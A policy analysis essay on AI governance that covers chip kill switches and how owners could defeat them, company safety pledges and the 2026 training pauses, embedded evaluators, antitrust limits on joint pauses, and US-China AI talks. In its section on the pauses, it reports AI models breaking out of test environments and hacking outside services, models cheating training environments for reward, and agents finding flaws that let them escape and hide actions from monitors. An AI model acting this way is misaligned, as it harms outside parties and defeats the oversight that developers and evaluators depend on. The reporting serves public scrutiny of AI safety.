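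An owner trying to disable the switch could tamper with the chips, or steal the key that signs the continue messages and issue its own. Outsiders could do great harm just by blocking the messages. Under Plan A, there would be millions of expert-level AI systems by the mid-2030s, and somebody could use them to find such weaknesses. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse this kind of task, but he concedes that the rule is awkward, because engineers have to look for the same weaknesses to fix them.

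Physical destruction is the backup if the switch fails, and it depends on who controls the territory around the data centres. An American government planning a breach might first send troops to Mongolia to defend its data centres. Davidson proposes keeping American forces out of Mongolia and the surrounding area, with matching rules for other countries. China could also capture the American chips. It would already control the continue messages, so the switch would not stop it from using them. If the chips needed messages from both governments, a captor could not use them, at least until its engineers found a way around the lock.

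The host countries have their own interests. Mongolia, a country of about 3.5 million people between China and Russia, would be hosting a large share of America's wealth on the understanding that China might bomb it. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres, especially if Canada were chosen because it is easy to attack. Mowshowitz doesn't think getting their agreement would be especially hard as long as the economics worked. Money might well win a host's consent at first, but the host could later raise its price, cut the power or elect a government that wanted the sites gone. The United States and China would then have to decide whether that counted as a breach.

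Placing data centres within a rival's reach also stops working when a third power catches up. If that power were Europe, it would presumably have to put some data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China, so neither could shut down all of Europe's compute alone. The United States would have to trust China to do its part, and China and Europe could cheat together.

Finally, neither side can switch off chips it doesn't know about. Plan A's designers expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and one participant in a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* expects that a secret project would struggle to stay undetected. By 2040, the missing 1.5% would be a tiny part of the world's total. But these chips would matter again after a shutdown. If China held all of them, they would add almost a fifth to its share in cold storage.

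### Stopping the chips instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. No new stockpile of chips would build up, so nobody would have to threaten to destroy one. Replying to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, an author of the plan wrote that stopping AI development might even be better than Plan A. The project doesn't recommend a complete stop because it expects such an agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for.

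Under a freeze, better software can leak to secret projects, so Davidson suggests tighter security and methods that work only on very large amounts of compute or on the legal projects' special hardware. A freeze would also force developers to rely sooner on AI systems whose reasoning they can't read.

He isn't sure which policy is safer, but thinks governments should start with the freeze because it is easier to reverse. If software progress proved too risky, they could build more data centres. If they built the data centres first and then found that the shutdown didn't work, they would have to destroy a large part of their economies to change course. This argument is strong if governments can enforce the freeze, but weaker if secret projects are the greater danger.

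Davidson's other worry is that if the deal collapsed without a shutdown, Plan A would have left China in a much better position to win the race than it is in today. The plan would let China nearly catch up in compute and give it the published algorithms. American opponents of the plan will probably raise this objection more often than dry tinder, and Chinese officials may see the better position as the main reason to sign.

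### Switches and keys shared among partners

William MacAskill's proposal for Forethought would give the leaders of all nine countries founding a joint project access to kill switches, in case the United States tried to take over the data centres. The proposal doesn't specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. If so, and if each founder had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or for selfish reasons, there would be a 17% chance each year of at least one wrongful shutdown. If six founders had to agree, wrongful shutdowns would be much rarer. But to stop the United States, six of its eight allies would then have to act together quickly against a country that defends several of them.

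Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, contrasts Plan A, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, with pause buttons that let a few actors cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. Plan A's version, if it works, lets any of a few actors cause a worldwide "compute winter", from which they would suffer too. Buterin considers this a big improvement. That holds only while retaliation is nearly certain, because China's first move would shut down only American chips.

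MacAskill also proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders, if technically feasible, so that decryption would need the consent of two thirds. Cryptographers have known how to divide a key this way since 1979. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and two people each know one point on the line. Together they can draw the line, but a line through only one of the points could cross the axis at any height. With nine countries, each would hold one point on a curve that can be drawn from any six of the points, but no fewer.

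Opening this lock depends only on how many countries take part, whereas the project's votes also depend on each country's share. The United States could veto the release of a model, but six of the other countries could decrypt the weights without US help, and half of the project's machines would be outside US territory.

Dividing the key protects the model's weights while they are stored, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the building may then try to copy them. The kill switch is meant for that stage, when the founders have already given their consent and can't take it back. Neither the divided key nor the kill switch would help after the host had moved a complete copy to chips outside the project.

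### What hardware exists

The mathematics for splitting cryptographic keys and signing short-lived licences is old, and some Nvidia chips can already attest to the software they have loaded. Great powers would need much more before either trusted that it could shut down the other's chips. Each chip would have to enforce its licence even if its owner had years to attack it in a private laboratory, and the owner's rival would have to be sure that the factory had not built in a way around the licence.

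Selling such chips is already politically difficult. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in a chip made for China, the company said that its chips had no kill switches and that building them in would be a gift to hackers. The newsletter *Kill Switch Or Chaos?* also reports Nvidia's denial. Nvidia's Chinese customers have their own reason to oppose kill switches, because American switches in Chinese data centres, without Chinese switches in American ones, would give control only to America.

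Plan A's monitoring equipment is closer to being ready than its switches. Alexander expects the technology for monitoring data centres to be ready in one to two years, and has recommended grants for groups building it. According to the Kokotajlo interview, the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo is still urging engineers to develop kits that would restrict existing chips to inference. The data centres in Mongolia and Canada, the exchange of "continue" messages, and the zones for factories and robots remain proposals.

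## How AI companies have kept their promises

In May 2024, 16 AI companies made safety promises at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks from its models it considers intolerable and how it will keep them below that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

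Each company could keep these promises whatever its rivals did. A promise to slow down together is harder to keep, because each company needs some assurance that the others are slowing down. Companies made both kinds of promises in 2026.

### Who published a framework

The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), citing an earlier source, reports that the number of signatories had grown to 20 by November 2025 and that eight of them still had no framework.

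The eight signatories that failed to publish a framework included all three Chinese ones: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Five of the other 17 signatories also failed to publish, so the numbers are too small to show that Chinese companies are less reliable. Seventeen Chinese developers made a separate set of voluntary safety commitments in 2024. Those are harder to assess than a published framework, which outsiders can compare with what the company does.

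It is also hard to judge whether companies have kept their promises by reading their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. But they also found the commitments so vague that it is difficult to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised. A company can easily comply with commitments this vague.

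### Promises that depend on rivals

Some frameworks include rules for when a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

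The reasoning for letting a company loosen its safeguards after a rival releases an equally dangerous system is that the company's caution then protects few people. But if several companies adopt a clause allowing this, the least careful one can free the rest to loosen their safeguards. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance a year of releasing a badly protected system, there is a 41% chance each year that at least one will, which would permit the others to follow.

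In February 2026, Anthropic changed its main promise, which was to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its control over them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled back this commitment in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

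A few months later, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's argument that a pause by one developer alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. The essay also says Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

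Those are the preferences of a player in an assurance game. But a company that intended to race anyway could say the same thing and lose nothing by it, as long as nobody could verify a joint pause.

### The pauses of 2026

The written policies were a poor guide to what companies did next. Anthropic stopped parts of its work twice within six months of dropping its pledge. OpenAI paused some of its most important training despite its clause about rivals.

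Most of the 2026 pauses came after AI systems attacked outsiders. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic then checked its records and reported three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems during tests.

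Much of the work that stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The tasks and their simulated surroundings are called environments.

| What stopped | How long | What ended it, by the company's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
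| OpenAI: its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs after a test of its defences |
| Anthropic: changes to its training environments | About a month from April | A rebuilt system and fresh checks of every repaired environment |
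| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | New rules for the testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A monitor that detects attempts to escape |

The pauses took computing power and staff time, and delayed product development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, privacy and reliability work in the spring, and that the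 company's product teams paused development of most new features.

Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but not how much it uses the model internally.

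OpenAI paused training twice, for 25 days in total. Felstead cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, even a company that stopped all work for two weeks would miss about 8% growth in task length, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept delay and expense, but not that it would give up its competitive position.

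It also had other reasons to stop, since a company whose models break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers. Anthropic's April freeze is better evidence of restraint because it came before the company had found those incidents. Staff had noticed that models were learning to earn rewards by cheating, and during the freeze they flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. In February, Anthropic had also discarded three days of training on one model for a similar reason. Even these decisions partly served profit as well as safety, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product.

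OpenAI and Anthropic announced these pauses themselves, and in their accounts neither named an outsider who had confirmed that the training stopped. They also decided when it was safe to resume. OpenAI would also decide for itself when its general promise applies, since it promises to slow or stop work on systems "we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard".

During the September pause, OpenAI set AI agents to attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one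 that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that they had not verified the fixes.

### Promises to slow down together

The first call for a joint slowdown was a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. According to Felstead, this was because no company could be confident the others would follow.

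The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, which came from inside the industry, asked the US government to support tools for a coordinated slowdown. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed, but the letter doesn't oblige the company to slow down.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan.

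1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei hopes a slowdown could gain a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability. Anthropic adopted the first step of his three-step plan without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding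 them would do little about the dangers of models used inside the companies, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

By late November, the companies had acted on the first step but only talked about the second. They had announced no shared limit on computing, training runs or the use of AI to improve AI, though OpenAI's chief lobbyist said in September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

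Anthropic also showed little sign of slowing down. On 5 November, METR reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The finding shows how much speed Anthropic would give up by slowing down. It doesn't prove that Amodei's call was insincere, because METR was already collecting its evidence when he published the call, and his plan depends on the other companies slowing down too.

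Amodei's second step leaves out Chinese developers. He argues that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he would limit China's access to chips in the meantime. American companies would therefore slow down together only as far as they believed their lead allowed, and they could disagree about how large that lead was.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

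In October, Anthropic also gave a six-person team from the non-profit METR employee-level access. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside large banks. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

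OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
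| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These are serious investigations by respected groups, but Mowshowitz concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge because they are brief, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and the company limits whom they may talk to. None of the four has the task Amodei put first, checking whether the company follows its own safety practices.

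The rules on publication matter as much as access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers can at least learn that something is missing.

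Anthropic kept similar control over METR's November report, a separate project that began before the embedded evaluators. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but METR said the redactions removed some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk.

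Employees can tell outside evaluators where to look, if they are not afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear persists, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less.

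### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

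Each company that signed the accord agreed to control its own risks, so it can comply without slowing down. The companies also choose their own auditors and methods, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both could report that they had complied.

OpenAI counts its November agreements as part of carrying out the accord. The signatories as a group still had most of the work to do when they met officials on 3 December. They agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. These deadlines are useful because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor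 on time, though not whether the auditor is any good.

### When slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

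The legal risk of a joint pause in AI development depends on how the companies arrange it. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a company stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Its competitors would be told and would stop work on similar models until the developers had dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and a high risk if they sign an agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor who orders the pauses would fall in between.

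Notification, verification and penalties for leaving would make a joint pause credible, but the same terms would help prove in court that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Courts may also reject safety as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

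Other lawyers are less worried. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. But it also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

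The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time, because together these could protect them from new competitors. OpenAI's lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

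A 2014 policy statement already allows competitors to share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown needs. The Justice Department can review a specific plan before companies carry it out, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Submitting a detailed plan would be better evidence of a company's intentions than asking for a general exemption.

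### What could make the promises binding

A contract with an evaluator is more definite than a public pledge, but only the company and the evaluator can enforce it, and they can agree to change it. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may hesitate to sue. Paying evaluators from a common fund, on terms no single company could change, would reduce that reluctance.

State laws go further. Anthropic backed transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects employees who report certain serious dangers. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, roughly the price of 29 Nvidia H100 chips at their release.

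Another weakness of the California law, besides the size of the fine, is that a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore can't punish a company for openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, though it can punish one for secretly breaking it.

Amodei now wants legislation that a company couldn't rewrite. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test models for dangers in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at a set threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that stop to obey a law aren't conspiring. An American law of this kind would bind the companies that now lead, but developers in China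 would stop only if the Chinese government made them.

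## How governments have kept their promises on AI

The American and Chinese governments have promised each other that they will talk about AI, report serious accidents and keep people in charge of weapons. Neither has promised to limit its computing power or to stop a training run. These promises are modest, but they show how the two governments word their commitments and how quickly they act on them. American policy on chips and foreign users is separate evidence of how far other countries can rely on American computing power.

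### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Fudan University traces the US-China talks on AI to November 2023, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco to start them. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". President Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a round in New York in September. A few days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

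*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House's September text, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese text. For Shenzhen, the American account comes from a television interview with Bessent and the Chinese account from state media.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
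| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI | China calls it AI and "respects the US side's wording" |
| Next talks (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Reporting accidents (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously | AI should always remain under human control |

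The September texts differ mainly in what they call AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability. In a binding treaty, a duty to report "SI incidents" could therefore cover either every serious AI accident or only accidents involving systems that don't exist yet.

The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen differ more. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to stay under human control. His wording is broader than Bessent's but doesn't rule out any specific action. Even under the American version, the governments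 still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

Other governments would find it very hard to check a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. An officer who approves an AI system's recommendation after ten seconds is technically involved, and a rival can't see how long he took. A human in charge also can't always correct bad information. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

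The nuclear promise is probably shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. It may still help officials in either country resist a future proposal to automate more of the launch decision.

### Did the November talks take place?

Both September texts set a deadline for the next talks. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that the spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department.

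Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also mentioned the channel for serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it was working.

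Taiwan's United Daily News then reported that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed talks for 27 November. They may well have met that day, but the report doesn't prove it. It is also unclear what any meeting produced, or whether an official in Beijing who needed to report an AI accident today would know whom to call in Washington.

The US and Chinese governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The two governments might also disagree about whether a company's failed test counts as an incident if nobody outside the company was harmed.

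The dialogue depends on trade relations too. China's commerce ministry describes the September round as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. China has suspended talks over unrelated disputes before, halting nuclear arms control discussions in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

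### What a hotline can do

None of the September terms provides for verification or enforcement, so War on the Rocks classes them as confidence-building measures. Rivals take these voluntary steps, as they did during the Cold War, to be less secretive and communicate better so that they don't start a conflict by accident.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next year, the two countries set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going there to investigate. Soviet forces might have seen the aircraft, but they could not have determined the purpose of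 the flight by watching it.

An AI accident could create the same uncertainty. Suppose B finds foreign AI agents inside its power grid and thinks there is a 20% chance that A sent them deliberately. Suppose also that A's government promptly reports 90% of genuine accidents and that an attacker would falsely report an accident 30% of the time. These invented numbers illustrate how a reporting channel changes B's judgement.

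| What B hears from A | Chance that the attack was deliberate |
| --- | --- |
| No channel exists | 20% |
| A reports an accident | 8% |
| A says nothing, although it usually reports accidents | 64% |
| A says nothing, and it reports only half of its accidents | 26% |

A good channel therefore makes silence look suspicious, which is dangerous if A's government is silent only because a company hasn't yet told it about the accident. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, called private companies a key missing element of the proposed system, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. For the channel to work well, each government would need a domestic rule requiring developers to report escaped or hostile agents within hours.

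### Rules for meetings at sea

The second example, the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, set rules of conduct for American and Soviet ships and aircraft, which had harassed one another for years. In 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and signal their intentions, and it barred them from aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

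Arms control limits what a state may own or build, so a state may gain an advantage by cheating. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement set no such limits. A navy gains little from secretly breaking a rule against collisions unless it wants a collision. The Incidents at Sea agreement could work without inspectors because both sides were in something close to an assurance game, in which each side prefers to comply as long as the other does.

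An AI agreement between two countries might forbid developers to test AI agents designed for cyberattacks on networks connected to the other country's power grid or hospitals. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggests starting with named contacts, emergency procedures and a scale for classifying incidents. He argues that such a system requires the two governments to admit that both are vulnerable, but not to trust each other.

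Confidence-building measures tend to fail when relations are at their worst. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Also in 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. According to War on the Rocks, such a departure from expected behaviour can at least be an early warning.

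The American and Chinese militaries hold annual talks to review their encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. China cancelled the talks in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. A dialogue on AI could easily be cancelled over a political dispute too.

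It also depends on Trump and Xi getting on well. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump assuring Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump leaves office in January 2029, and a pause of the length proposed in Plan A would extend beyond that date.

### Why each side distrusts a limit

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". He agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add new safety rules because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent argues that this lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. For officials who think this way, the worst outcome of a pause is that the United States complies and loses its lead.

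Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that would stop it from catching up. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said fairness between China and the United States includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October he called for rules that apply worldwide. After reports that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI in November, his ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports.

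Both governments have reasons besides safety for these positions. China, as the follower, naturally wants rules against pulling ahead, and its own five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The country in the lead can be expected to describe that lead as protection for everyone.

The two positions conflict over the American lead, because an equal cap would erase it and a freeze would preserve it. An agreement might let the lead shrink to a set size, but the two governments would first have to agree on how large it is now.

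They also disagree about how China has narrowed it so far. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless.

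Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about whether the Chinese firms took the answers without permission, and on what scale. Neither the accusation nor the denial establishes how much the firms gained.

If the accusation is right, a Chinese developer could keep learning from existing American models during a pause, because American companies would still sell access to them and the developer wouldn't need a forbidden training run. Such learning is a form of diffusion, which accounts for most of the follower's progress in Gan's model. Washington might therefore want a pause agreement to restrict Chinese access to American models, but that access is one of the few benefits it could offer Beijing in return for agreeing.

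### Changing rules on chips

The other obvious inducement is a promise to sell China more chips. Beijing can judge that promise by how long earlier American rules lasted.

| Date | Change in American policy | Effect on China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | The controls extend to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules | Tighter |
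| April 2025 | Nvidia also needs a licence for the H20, a slower chip made for China | Tighter |
| July and August 2025 | The government allows H20 sales again and asks for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the H200, with 25% going to the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | New rules restrict remote access to advanced chips, including rented ones in other countries | Tighter |

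In April 2025, Chinese companies could not be sure of being able to buy the H20. Eight months later, Trump offered them the H200, which performs nearly seven times as many sixteen-bit operations a second. In November 2026, the H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence.

None of these changes broke an agreement on AI, because the September texts don't mention chips. The latest rules came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi met Trump and repeated his call for cooperation on AI safety. The dialogue can apparently continue despite at least one dispute of this kind.

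The reversals seem to have affected what China buys. Bessent says Chinese firms have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply of chips, and he thinks they are many years behind. His account supports the administration's case that its policy works, so it deserves some caution. But a buyer that expects the rules to change again has good reason to invest in slower chips that nobody can withhold. The more China does this, the less Washington can achieve in later negotiations by offering chips or threatening to cut them off.

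The president can make most of these changes without Congress, so a Chinese negotiator would want any promised chips guaranteed by law or delivered in advance.

### What other countries can count on

Friendly countries face a milder version of the same uncertainty. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including Poland, a NATO ally. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to start complying. Until then, Poland's future supply of chips depended on whether the new administration would keep the caps.

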